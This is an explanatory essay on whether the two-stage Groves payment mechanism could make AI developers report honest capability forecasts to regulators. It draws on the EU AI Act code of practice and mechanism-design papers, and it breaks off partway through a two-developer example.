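# Would paying AI developers after the outcome make their capability forecasts honest? The two-stage Groves mechanism examined

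## What AI developers are asked to forecast, and why they might shade the answer

A capability forecast is an AI developer's stated probabilities for what its future models will be able to do, and by when. Governments want these forecasts because safeguards take time to build, and because a developer usually knows more than any outsider about what its next model can do. But the developer also has reasons to distort its forecast. Since the 1970s, economists have designed payment rules to make honesty profitable for people with private information. One of them, the two-stage Groves mechanism, published by the economist Claudio Mezzetti in 2004, seems at first to suit forecasting well, because players report, someone makes a decision, and money changes hands only after the outcome is known. No regulator is known to have tried it on AI developers. Whether it could work on them depends a good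 deal on what they have to forecast, who reads their forecasts, and what they believe about one another.

### The European duty to forecast

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories.

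Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the forecasting duty. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides serious risks into tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. A developer might set one tier at the point where a model gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. For every risk with tiers, the developer must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other providers. The duty applies whether or not the developer sells the model, so a developer can cross a tier well before anyone outside could notice.

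Signatories also have two looser duties. In the report that accompanies each new model, a signatory must describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in capability. When it reviews its framework, at least once a year, it must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following twelve months. Neither duty requires probabilities. Under the preamble, what signatories tell the regulator about future developments "will be understood as subject to change".

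The regulator, the Commission's AI Office, set up a Signatory Taskforce in February 2026 to help companies apply the code consistently. On 27 March, Taskforce members reportedly discussed a more regular exercise, with forecasts collected twice a year, pooled across companies and anonymised. The AI Office does not appear to have taken the idea further. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the 17 July meeting, where members discussed monitoring models after release, competitive pressure and copyright, and it does not mention forecasts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the guidance that followed in October, covers who inside a company is responsible for risk.

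If the forecasts were pooled, a company would gain little by lying, but the lie would also be hard to trace. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. In a pool of ten, a company that believes 0.4 and submits 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.03. If the names are removed before the AI Office sees the numbers, nobody can later reward or penalise a company for its own forecast, so none of the payment rules discussed below would work. To use those rules, the AI Office would have to keep the names and hide them only from the other companies, and in an industry this small an outlying date might still reveal which company submitted it.

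### Penalties for lying, none for being wrong

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The AI Act allows these fines for breaching its obligations and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It doesn't fine developers for sincere forecasts that turn out wrong or reward them for accurate ones.

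One clause comes close to scoring companies on the accuracy of their past assessments. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of its own assessments, considering, for example, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past assessments were too low should therefore leave a wider margin. But the company works out the margin itself, and no money depends on it.

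California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, does not require developers to forecast the capabilities of models that don't exist yet. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A Californian developer that volunteers a forecast is therefore in much the same position as a European signatory, in that it risks a penalty if a regulator proves it lied but not if it was merely wrong.

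### Why the answer depends on who is listening

Suppose a developer privately puts the chance of crossing its next biological tier within a year at 0.4. Under the European code, it has already outlined the safeguards that tier will require. A signatory must also take measures before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable. These can include restricting the model or keeping it off the market. A high forecast brings the cost of these steps forward, so the developer can delay it by reporting a low number. If the model then crosses the tier early, the developer can cite the preamble and say that plans change.

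The AI Office may struggle to dispute a developer's forecast. In July 2025 the drafting chairs complained that nobody at the office had the job of monitoring the frontier of AI development, and they asked the Commission to create a foresight unit staffed by people with a record of technical work.

Developers have the opposite incentive with investors, to whom a forecast of 0.4 sounds timid. Much of what investors pay for in an AI company is the expected earnings of models it has not built, and the same expectation helps the company recruit researchers and sign long contracts for computing power. The law again targets lies more than errors. A US statute of 1995 shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they carry meaningful cautionary language, or if a plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. Since a signatory gives its forecast to the AI Office in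 a confidential document, it can tell the office and investors different things without either noticing. Publishing a single number would at least force it to give both the same forecast.

Either bias can reverse. A leading developer might gain from alarming a regulator if the resulting rules would burden its competitors more. A developer that expects a disappointing year might lower investors' expectations early. Competitors also pay attention to these forecasts. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to reconsider its own safety approach because a rival has deployed a potentially unsafe model. Where such a clause exists, one company's claim about its next model can affect how carefully another company builds. The AI Office told the July meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, as a second summary, CADE's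 *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, also records.

A gap between developers' forecasts and outsiders' forecasts is not enough to show that developers are biased. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from a large group of experts and found that the vast majority fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may be exaggerating, or they may be candid and better informed, since they can look at unreleased models and most of the panel cannot.

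### An inaccurate forecast can be honest

A regulator can check whether a forecast matches what happened, which makes it accurate, but not whether it matches what the developer believed, which makes it honest. If a developer states 0.4 and then crosses the tier, that doesn't show the forecast was mistaken, because about four in ten events with that probability should occur. Sincere forecasters can also miss in a consistent direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey on AI progress in 2025, whose participants had no obvious reason to shade their answers. Their combined forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. A regulator who inferred dishonesty from the revenue miss would probably have been wrong.

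A developer can also state its real belief about a badly chosen event. Signatories define their own tiers, and Martino Lena objects that compliance and "frontier" safety still rest partly on the providers' own criteria. A company that sets its next tier conveniently high can sincerely forecast a late date for reaching it. Paying for honest probabilities would not correct this, so someone other than the forecaster has to define the event before forecasting begins.

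### Paying by the score

Once the event is fixed, a standard way to reward a forecaster for honesty is a proper scoring rule, a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected value. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Under this rule, the developer loses (*x* − *r*)², where *x* is 1 if it crosses the tier within the year and 0 if it does not, and *r* is the probability it reported.

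If its real belief is *p*, its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can change it. The term (*p* − *r*)² is the expected loss that shading adds, and it is zero only when *r* = *p*. A developer that believes the probability is 0.4 and reports 0.4 expects to lose 0.24. If it reports 0.1 instead, it expects to lose 0.33, so shading adds 0.09 to its expected loss.

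Squaring the error matters because a regulator that charged the plain distance between report and outcome would reward lying, even though the rule would look like a reward for accuracy. The same developer would expect to lose 0.4(1 − *r*) + 0.6*r*, or 0.4 + 0.2*r*, which is smallest at *r* = 0. It would do best to report that the crossing was impossible, despite believing it had a 40% chance.

Properness assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score, which is an important limit here. In an invented example, the regulator orders €5 million of safeguards whenever a developer reports a probability of 0.3 or more of crossing the tier, and it charges €10 million times the quadratic loss. A developer that believes the probability is 0.4 can avoid the safeguards by reporting 0.29. This raises its expected charge by 0.11² × €10 million, or €121,000, and saves it €5 million. To make honesty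 the better choice, the regulator would have to raise the scale from €10 million to about €413 million. An honest developer would then lose roughly €66 million if it did not cross the tier and €149 million if it did, which is a large bet to force on a company that has done nothing wrong. Small lies are the hardest to deter because the penalty shrinks with the square of the distance from the truth, while the gain from staying under the threshold stays the same.

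A developer also has some control over the event it forecasts. If it has predicted a late crossing, it can hold back a training run or postpone the test that would reveal a crossing, and then earn a good score for a prediction it helped make true.

### The Groves idea

In 1973, the economist Theodore Groves proposed a scheme in which players report what they know and a planner chooses whatever gives the group the highest total value according to those reports. The planner then pays each player the value that everyone else receives, plus or minus an amount that the player's own report cannot change. This payment, added to the value the player gets directly, makes the player's interest the same as the group's. Suppose a developer could save €5 million by lying to persuade the regulator to delay safeguards, and the delay would cost the other players €20 million. The lie would reduce the developer's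 Groves payment by €20 million, leaving it €15 million worse off. The regulator does not have to guess how large a fine would deter the lie, because the payment already accounts for the harm to the others.

In Groves's original setting, where each player knows what every decision is worth to it, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other players do. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to her, however the others bid.

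Capability forecasts do not fit that setting. One developer's unpublished test results can affect what a decision is worth to the others, since they may show how soon a dangerous technique will spread or how much a shared safeguard will be needed. Economists call this interdependent values. Without seeing those results, a rival cannot accurately say in advance what early safeguards are worth to it, and a payment based on its guess would also be wrong. Mezzetti's mechanism therefore has two stages, and bases payments on the value each player reports after the outcome is known.

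Mezzetti's version gives a weaker guarantee. Truth is an ex post equilibrium, which means that it is each player's best reply when the others are truthful, whatever private information they turn out to have. It may not be the best reply to a lie. Suppose a regulator averages the forecasts of developers A and B, the average of their honest forecasts would lead to the best decision, and B always reports 0.2 too low. A's payment rises with the quality of the decision, so A does best to report 0.2 too high to correct the average. If B were honest, A would have no reason to exaggerate. Each developer therefore has to trust that its rivals are honest, but does not have to guess what they know. This is still less demanding than the Bayesian equilibrium common in economic theory, in which truth is best only on average, over the information a player thinks the others are likely to hold.

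### What everyone would have to know

Turning the separate forecasts into one decision takes more than a probability from each developer. If developers A and B each have a 0.4 chance of crossing a tier next year, and their results are independent, the chance that both cross is 0.16. If both depend on the same new training method, it could be as high as 0.4, and if they are bidding for a supply of chips that only one of them can get, it could be zero. A regulator preparing for two dangerous models at once would plan quite differently in each case, even though the individual probabilities are the same. These differences appear in the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the developers' outcomes.

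Models of mechanisms commonly assume that the joint distribution is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. AI developers would have to agree, before any of them looked at its own results, on how likely every combination of results was, and be sure that the others agreed too. Even outside experts show little sign of such agreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts to disagreement between individuals, and the other half to each individual's own uncertainty. Disagreement does not by itself rule out a shared starting point, because two people can begin with the same probabilities and see different evidence. But developers keep their unreleased results from one another, so they have to guess how closely a rival's progress tracks their own.

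The regulator also has to guess how the developers' evidence is related. Suppose A and B both honestly report a 0.4 chance that a new training method will work, and each would have said 0.1 a year ago. If both changed their forecasts because they read the same published result, the second report adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.4. If each ran an independent experiment that raised the odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, the two experiments together raise the odds thirty-six-fold, to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8. Both reports are honest in either case, but a regulator who does not know which case applies cannot tell whether to act on 0.4 or 0.8.

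## How the two-stage Groves payment works, and the proof that truth pays

Suppose for now that the regulator knows how to combine the developers' evidence, so that honest forecasts would lead it to the best decision. It still has to get honest forecasts, and Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that it can, as long as every player sees what the decision was worth to it before the regulator settles payments. Earlier economists had proved efficient schemes impossible in this setting, but they had implicitly assumed that players never observe those values.

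### The order of play

1. Each player sends the regulator a first report of what it privately knows. For a developer, this is its capability forecast.
2. The regulator takes the reports as true and picks the decision with the highest total value to all the players.
3. The decision takes effect, and each player sees its realised value, meaning what the decision turned out to be worth to it before any payment.
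4. Each player sends a second report, which states that value.
5. The regulator makes each player a Groves payment, based on the sum of the values that all the *other* players reported.

A player can be a developer or a public agency that represents everyone else. If the others lose from the decision, the sum in step 5 is negative and the player has to pay.

### Why the regulator has to wait for the outcome

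Suppose one developer, A, faces either strict or light safeguards. Strict safeguards cost A 10. Light safeguards cost A nothing, but the public suffers a harm of 50 if A's next model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, the expected harm under light safeguards is 50*p*, so strict safeguards are better when *p* exceeds 0.2. If A privately believes that *p* is 0.4 and there are no payments, A reports a probability below 0.2 to get light safeguards. This saves A 10 but leaves the public with an expected loss of 20.

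An ordinary Groves payment, settled at the time of the decision, does not make A report honestly. The regulator would charge A for the harm it expects light safeguards to do, but its only estimate of that harm comes from A. If A falsely reports a probability of zero, it gets light safeguards and is charged 50 × 0 = 0. This cannot happen in Groves's original setting, because nothing a player knows affects what a decision is worth to anyone else.

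*Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, an earlier working paper (Mezzetti, 2003), gives an example suggesting that even a cleverer payment could not avoid the wait for the outcome. A seller owns the drilling rights to a tract of land. Only the seller knows the quantity of oil, *q*, and its own fixed cost of extraction, *c*. The tract is worth 2*q* − *c* to the seller and *q* to the buyer, who has no private information. The tract should therefore go to the buyer when *c* is greater than *q*.

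An example that fits his conditions shows the difficulty. Suppose a rich tract has *q* = 1.8 and *c* = 1.9. It is worth 1.7 to its owner and 1.8 to the buyer, so the owner should sell. A poor tract has *q* = 1.2 and *c* = 1.1. It is worth 1.3 to its owner and 1.2 to the buyer, so the owner should keep it. If payments depend only on what the owner says, no payment works for both tracts. Selling has to pay at least 1.7 more than keeping, or the owner of the rich tract won't sell, but it can pay at most 1.3 more, or the owner of the poor tract will pretend to have a rich one and sell.

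Paying the seller after the outcome is known solves the problem. The buyer takes over the tract, finds out how much oil it holds and reports what the tract was worth, and the seller receives that amount. The owner of the rich tract sells, because it gets 1.8 by selling and 1.7 by keeping. The owner of the poor tract gets 1.2 by selling and 1.3 by keeping, so it keeps the tract. The buyer pays the value of *q* that the seller stated at the start, so its later report can't change what it pays. If both are honest, the buyer pays what the seller receives.

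One-stage payments fail in general. According to *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001), an efficient one-stage scheme exists only if a "congruence condition" holds, meaning that one piece of information must substitute for another at the same rate in a player's private payoff as in the social choice. The oil tract violates this condition because one extra unit of oil makes up for two extra units of extraction cost for the seller, but for only one in deciding who should own the tract. Such mismatches are normal when players hold several pieces of private information. A later survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005), reports more broadly that once two players each have at least two dimensions of private information that matters to others, truth-telling is generally not an ex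 post equilibrium of any one-stage rule that uses that information.

There are exceptions when each player has only one piece of private information, but even then that information generally has to affect the player's own value more than anyone else's. AI developers don't look like an exception, because a developer knows at least its chance of crossing the threshold and what safeguards would cost it, and in the running example the chance of a crossing matters only to the public. If A's cost were private too, a regulator that offered a fixed sum for accepting strict safeguards would attract every developer whose cost was below that sum, whether or not its model was dangerous.

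### The proof

Write θ for everything the players privately know between them, and *u*ⱼ(*x*, θ) for what decision *x* is worth to player *j*. Let *d*(θ) be the efficient decision, the one with the highest total value. Now suppose that every player except *i* is honest in both reports, and that *i* sends a false first report, which leads the regulator to choose *x′*. Leaving aside the amount that *i*'s reports cannot change, player *i* ends up with

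*u*ᵢ(*x′*, θ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *u*ⱼ(*x′*, θ) = Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*x′*, θ) ≤ Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*d*(θ), θ).

The first term is the value that *i* receives directly, and the sum next to it is the Groves payment. Together they equal the whole group's value from *x′*. By definition, no decision gives the group more value than *d*(θ), and *i* can get *d*(θ) by telling the truth, so lying cannot leave *i* better off.

This works because the payment contains the real θ. The other players report what they actually experienced, which depends on what *i* really knew, even if *i* misreported it. In a one-stage scheme, the regulator would have to calculate the other players' values from *i*'s false report, and the truth would no longer maximise the sum of the two terms.

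The argument does not use the probabilities that *i* assigns to the others' information, so truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium. If players care only about expected money, the result also holds when a realised value depends partly on chance, as when a model may or may not cross a threshold, because the same inequality holds for expected values.

Truth-telling is not the only equilibrium, as Mezzetti points out, so players who expect one another to lie may keep lying. He thinks more elaborate rules could remove the dishonest equilibria, but he doesn't construct any.

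In the running example, A now pays 50 if the regulator chose light safeguards and the model later crosses the threshold. With *p* = 0.4, A gets strict safeguards and a result of −10 if it is honest, but expects −20 if it lies and gets light safeguards. The rule also discourages exaggeration, because a developer that believes *p* is 0.1 expects −5 if it tells the truth and gets −10 if it overstates *p* and the regulator chooses strict safeguards.

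### With one developer, the rule is strict liability

A's payment amounts to strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it, careless or not. A regulator that wants only the right safeguards from a single developer doesn't need a forecasting scheme. It could let A choose its own safeguards and charge it for any harm. A would then pick strict ones whenever *p* exceeded 0.2, and the public would be just as well off.

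The charge has one advantage over the quadratic score, under which a developer can gain by holding back a training run to make its own prediction come true. Because A bears the public's full loss, it gains exactly as much as the public does from avoiding a crossing. However, A also gains from hiding a crossing if it can.

The payment gives A no reason to report its exact belief. With *p* = 0.4, reports of 0.21, 0.4 and 0.99 all lead to strict safeguards and a result of −10. The regulator therefore learns only which side of 0.2 A's belief is on. No one could rely on the reported number for another purpose, such as deciding how many inspectors to train.

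Uncertainty about the threshold would help. Suppose A has to report before anyone knows what strict safeguards will cost, and the cost then turns out to be anything from 0 to 50 with equal likelihood. The regulator imposes them if the cost is below 50*r*, where *r* is A's report. A then pays the cost of the safeguards when it is below 50*r*, and otherwise expects to pay 50*p* for the harm. Its average loss is

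25*r*² + 50*p*(1 − *r*) = 25(*r* − *p*)² + 50*p* − 25*p*².

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is the quadratic score on a different scale. Each possible cost sets a different threshold for the forecast, and A does best when every comparison is right, which requires *r* = *p*. A regulator with many grades of safeguard would get some of the same effect. But the incentive is weak. A developer that believes the probability is 0.4 and reports 0.1 expects to lose only 2.25.

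With a second developer, the Groves rule does more than liability. Suppose strict safeguards would also bind B and cost it another 10, so that they are worth imposing only if *p* exceeds 0.4. If A believes *p* is 0.3, light safeguards are better, because their expected harm of 15 is less than the total cost of 20 for strict ones. Under plain liability A would exaggerate, because strict safeguards would cost it only 10 and light ones an expected 15. The Groves payment also charges A for B's 10, so A faces the full 20 and reports honestly. This would also deter a developer from alarming a regulator to burden its competitors, provided that those competitors tell the truth about their costs.

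### Nothing holds the second report to the truth

B has no financial reason either to tell the truth or to lie about its costs. Each player's payment depends on the values that the others report, so B's second report changes everyone's payment except its own. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this "a major weakness" of an otherwise elegant mechanism, since honesty at this stage is only assumed. The proof above needs that assumption because it begins by supposing that the others are honest in both reports.

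Mezzetti makes a player's payment independent of the value it reports in order to remove the motive to lie. Only the player knows its realised value, so if its payment rose with the value it reported, it would report whatever paid best. Removing that motive is enough for the theorem, but it seems fragile among competing companies, since any small outside motive can decide what a player reports when the mechanism gives it no motive at all.

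The easiest abuse is for two companies, A and B, to agree that each will add the same amount, *K*, to the value it reports. Each company's payment is the sum of the others' reported values, so both payments rise by *K*. If *K* is 100, each company gains 100 and the regulator loses 200. Neither company has to give up anything or trust the other much, and the rule sets no limit on *K*.

A company can also lie in its second report, without reducing its own payment, and so give its rival a reason to lie in the first. When *p* is 0.6, strict safeguards cost A and B 10 each, and light safeguards do an expected harm of 30. If B plans to claim afterwards that strict safeguards cost it 25, A will lose 35 under strict safeguards, its own 10 plus B's false 25. Under light safeguards, A would lose only 30 on average. If A expects B's lie, it will understate *p* to steer the regulator towards light safeguards,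 which is the wrong decision.

Players may also be honestly mistaken about what a decision was worth to them. A developer asked what a year of lighter rules had been worth, for example, would have to estimate what its sales, costs and reputation would have been without them. In a footnote on criticisms of the mechanism, *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) cites Jehiel and Moldovanu's objection that people often have noisy, subjective impressions of the state of the world that determines their payoffs. The same footnote lists moral hazard (players changing their behaviour once the rule protects them) and the difficulty of verifying what players report.

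### Fines and penalties for inconsistency

Mezzetti has another scheme, called "shoot the liar", which uses the second report to catch lies in the first. Two bidders compete for an object. Each has a private signal between 0 and 1, and the object is worth a bidder's own signal plus a known fraction of the other's. Whoever reports the higher signal wins, pays what the object would be worth to it if both reports were true, and then reports the value it found. If that value differs from the price, the loser pays a large fine, because if the winner was honest, the difference means that the loser lied.

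A bidder with a signal of 0.8 might report 0.5 to pay less. Against an honest rival, it wins half the time and saves 0.3, an average gain of 0.15. The other half of the time it loses, and the winner's report exposes the lie. A fine of 3 therefore costs it 1.5 on average, ten times the gain. Mezzetti shows that the threat of a fine deters lying whenever a lie that might be profitable has some chance of showing up in other players' values.

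Under this scheme, the bidders gain nothing by inflating each other's values by *K*, because a surprising report can only trigger a fine. They could still agree to report low signals from the start and have the winner confirm the false value, at the seller's expense. The winner is also still indifferent about its second report, and can now ruin the loser by reporting a single false number.

Nath and Zoeter remove the indifference by penalising the player who makes the second report. Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, use the same device in a setting where players report again and again as their circumstances change. From each player's payment they subtract

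(value the player reports − value implied by everyone's first reports)².

If the others are honest and the player's first report was honest, the implied value is the true one. Any other second report costs the player money, so truth is strictly the best choice. The *K* agreement also becomes unprofitable for any *K* above 1, since each player would lose *K*² to gain *K*.

But the penalty rewards second reports that are consistent with the first, so it rewards truth only if the first reports were true. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the regulator publishes the first reports. A player could then lie in its forecast, and the others would do best to report the values that the published figures imply, so the lie would go undetected. Mezzetti's original payment still works if the first reports are published, because players are indifferent between possible second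 reports and have no reason to adjust them to match the published figures. A regulator that used the strict version would have to keep the forecasts secret until everyone had reported twice, and would give up the benefit of making a company tell its investors and its regulator the same thing.

Capability forecasts create a worse problem. Nath and colleagues assume that the players' combined information determines what a decision is worth to each of them, but a forecast leaves the outcome open. Suppose A reports 0.1 and gets light safeguards. The implied value to the public is −5, but the real value will be either 0 or −50. An agency that honestly reported a loss of 50 would incur a penalty of 45², or 2,025, while one that reported a loss of 5 would pay nothing, so the agency would report 5 whatever happened. A would then pay for the harm it had forecast instead of the harm it caused, and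 would do best to forecast none, as in the one-stage scheme. A fine for surprises wouldn't work either, because a crossing after a forecast of 0.1 is unlikely but doesn't prove that the forecast was dishonest.

### Using the second report for a second decision

A recent design for electricity markets uses the second report. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (Singhal, Mitridati and Romao, 2026) starts from the problem that wind farms have reason to hide how uncertain their output is, since a grid operator that knew would be less likely to use them. In the paper's scheme, each producer reports a probability distribution for its output a day ahead, and the operator decides which producers to commit and how much reserve capacity to buy. The next day, the producers report what they can actually generate, and the operator sets how much each must deliver and calls on the reserves.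 The producers' payments depend on both rounds.

A false second report now costs the producer money, because it leads the operator to set the wrong volumes, which raises the cost of running the system, and the payment rule passes that increase on to the producer. Singhal and colleagues prove that at both stages, a producer does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. They also simulated a market with five producers, each expected to deliver 20 megawatt-hours but with different levels of uncertainty. Payments fell as a producer's uncertainty rose, and no producer could gain by misreporting its own uncertainty while the others were honest.

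This is close in form to what an AI regulator would want, a full probability distribution followed by a fact. But on the day, a producer's output directly affects only its own costs, such as the cost of adjusting to the volume the operator requests, whereas an AI model crossing a dangerous threshold matters mostly to other people. If the regulator calculated the public's loss from A's own report that nothing had happened, A would escape the charge. The interdependence that made the one-stage scheme fail would then return in the second stage.

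### Measuring the outcome from outside

The regulator could instead measure the state of the world, without asking the players for a second report. Bergemann and colleagues study players who each know something about a common state and also have private preferences. Their regulator asks for both in one round of reports and makes the decision. It then obtains an estimate of the state from data that the players did not supply. It pays each player what the decision was worth to the others, calculated from the estimate and the preferences the others reported at the start. Online advertising already uses this idea. Advertisers may know something about how often users will click, but they pay by the clicks that actually occur.

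How accurate the regulator's estimate of the state must be depends on how the players' values vary with the state. If the regulator observes the state exactly, telling the truth is each player's best reply when the others do. The same holds for a noisy estimate that is right on average, provided everyone's value is linear in the state. If values are nonlinear but reasonably well behaved, and the estimate becomes exact as data accumulate, enough data can make the possible gain from lying arbitrarily small, though not zero. These results require everyone to know how the estimate's errors are distributed.

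The running example is a favourable case because the public's loss, 50 if there is a crossing and nothing otherwise, counts as linear. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses a quarter of crossings. If the regulator charges 50 each time the test detects one, a developer that believes *p* is 0.25 expects to pay 50 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 9.4. That is less than the 10 that strict safeguards cost, so the developer understates *p*, although the true expected harm is 12.5. Raising the charge to 50 ÷ 0.75, about 67, brings the expected payment back to 12.5 and restores the incentive to report *p* truthfully. This correction requires that the regulator know the test's miss rate and that the developer be unable to raise it, which is demanding for tests of real AI capabilities.

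An outside estimate settles what happened but not what it was worth, so B still has to say at the start how costly strict safeguards would be, and A's payment depends on that answer. But B's answer also affects the decision, and through it B's own payment, so B is no longer indifferent about what to say. Two companies acting together could still coordinate their stated costs. Of the remedies discussed here, outside measurement looks the most promising for capability forecasts, because it is the only one that both handles a crossing that was possible but not certain and avoids relying on a report from someone with nothing at stake.

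### Who pays, and who would take part

Paying every player the value that all the others receive is expensive. With ten players and a decision worth 100 in total, the regulator would hand out 900. To avoid this, it can subtract an amount that the player cannot influence from each payment. Mezzetti suggests subtracting the most that the others could have received under any decision and any information the player might have had. The regulator then never makes a net payment, and truthful reporting remains an ex post equilibrium.

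Making the players' payments add up to exactly zero is harder. In the running example, handing A's charge to the public as compensation would balance the budget, but the people who report the harm would receive what they report, so they would gain by exaggerating it. In the general case, Mezzetti balances the budget with charges calculated from expected values. Truth-telling is then only a Bayesian equilibrium, so the players need a shared view of one another's likely information, which the ex post version did not require. The budget also balances only if everyone is honest.

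The balanced rule also gives players less reason to gather information. Under the unbalanced rule, a developer that pays for better tests of its own unreleased model receives the whole benefit of the better decision. Under the balanced rule, it receives that benefit divided by the number of players. With ten players, a test that cost 2 and improved the decision by 10 would be worth only 1 to the developer, so it would not run the test. For capability forecasts, this may matter more than a balanced budget, since an honest forecast is of little use if the developer has not tested its model.

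Players may also refuse to join. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, examine a sale in which the seller and buyer each have a private signal, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each values the object at their own signal plus a fraction of the other's. They prove that Mezzetti's balanced mechanism always leads to the efficient trade but never gets every possible seller and buyer to take part willingly, even if the two sides can agree on a fixed payment to whichever is reluctant.

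The shortfall can be large. When both fractions are one half, the trade creates an average gain of 1/12. Their formulas imply that an outsider would have to contribute 1/3, four times that gain, to keep every type of seller and buyer participating.

Kunimoto and Zhang offer a replacement in which money changes hands only if the object is sold, and a player pays a penalty if the other's realised value contradicts the first reports. It achieves voluntary trade as long as the buyer's value does not depend too much more on the seller's signal than the seller's value depends on the buyer's signal. Fractions of 1/3 for the seller and 1/2 for the buyer satisfy this condition, but 1/2 and 4/5 do not. Like the other schemes that punish contradictions, it requires values that follow exactly from what the players know. Kunimoto and Zhang also concede that owning a thing does not always reveal what it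 is worth, as with a work of art whose value lies in other people's opinion of it.

A regulator with legal power over developers does not need their consent. But the European forecasting duty is part of a code that companies choose to sign, so a company that expected to lose by signing could stay out. In the running example, a developer that believes *p* is 0.4 expects −10 under the rule and zero without it, so it would want at least 10 to take part. Since the regulator does not know *p* in advance, it would have to offer 10 to every developer. A developer with no dangerous model in prospect could truthfully forecast that it would cross no threshold and keep all 10. One that believed *p* was 0.1 would come out 5 ahead on average, assuming it could pay the 50 it would still owe if its model crossed the threshold.

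## One round of forecasts when the joint distribution is private

The proof that developers do best by forecasting honestly assumed that honest forecasts would lead the regulator to the best decision. With one developer this is a weak assumption, because the regulator can adopt the developer's probability. With two or more, the regulator has to combine their forecasts, and each developer has its own opinion about how to do that. A developer that expects the regulator to combine honest forecasts wrongly can correct the mistake by misreporting its own forecast, and the Groves payment rewards it for doing so.

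### What the proof takes as shared

The first of the two kinds of probability involved is how likely each player is to hold a given piece of private information. The proof does not use this probability, so truth-telling remains an equilibrium "for any prior distribution over types", as Mezzetti puts it. A player's type is everything that player privately knows.

The other kind is how likely each outcome is given everyone's information, and the proof does need agreement on this. In *u*ⱼ(*x*, θ), the information θ is private but the function *u*ⱼ is not. The regulator uses the function to choose a decision, and the proof assumes that each player would judge the alternatives with the same function.

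One of Mezzetti's examples depends on this assumption. The seller of the oil tract knows only the expected quantity of oil, and chance determines the actual quantity. The scheme still works because Mezzetti takes the seller's figure to be the true expectation and nobody else in the example has any information with which to dispute it. Two developers working on similar models, however, have information with which to dispute each other's forecasts.

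Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022), in *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games*, state the assumption more strongly when they summarize Mezzetti's scheme. They say that each player privately knows the distribution of its own values, while the joint distribution of all the players' values is common knowledge. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because anyone who knows the joint distribution can work out each player's own distribution. The summary is accurate if "joint distribution" means the probabilities of outcomes given everyone's information, but it overstates what truth-telling requires if the term means the distribution from which the players' private information comes.

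Suppose developer A honestly puts its own chance of crossing a dangerous threshold at 0.3, and developer B honestly puts its own at 0.05. A regulator that treats the two events as independent puts the chance of at least one crossing at 1 − 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.335. The proof applies only if A accepts B's forecast, B accepts A's, and both accept that the events are independent.

### Two developers who disagree

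Suppose strict safeguards cost A and B 10 each, and light safeguards cost the public 50 if either company crosses. Strict safeguards are then better when the chance of at least one crossing exceeds 20/50, or 0.4. If A and B honestly report 0.3 and 0.05, the regulator expects light safeguards to cost the public 16.75, which is less than 20, so it chooses them.

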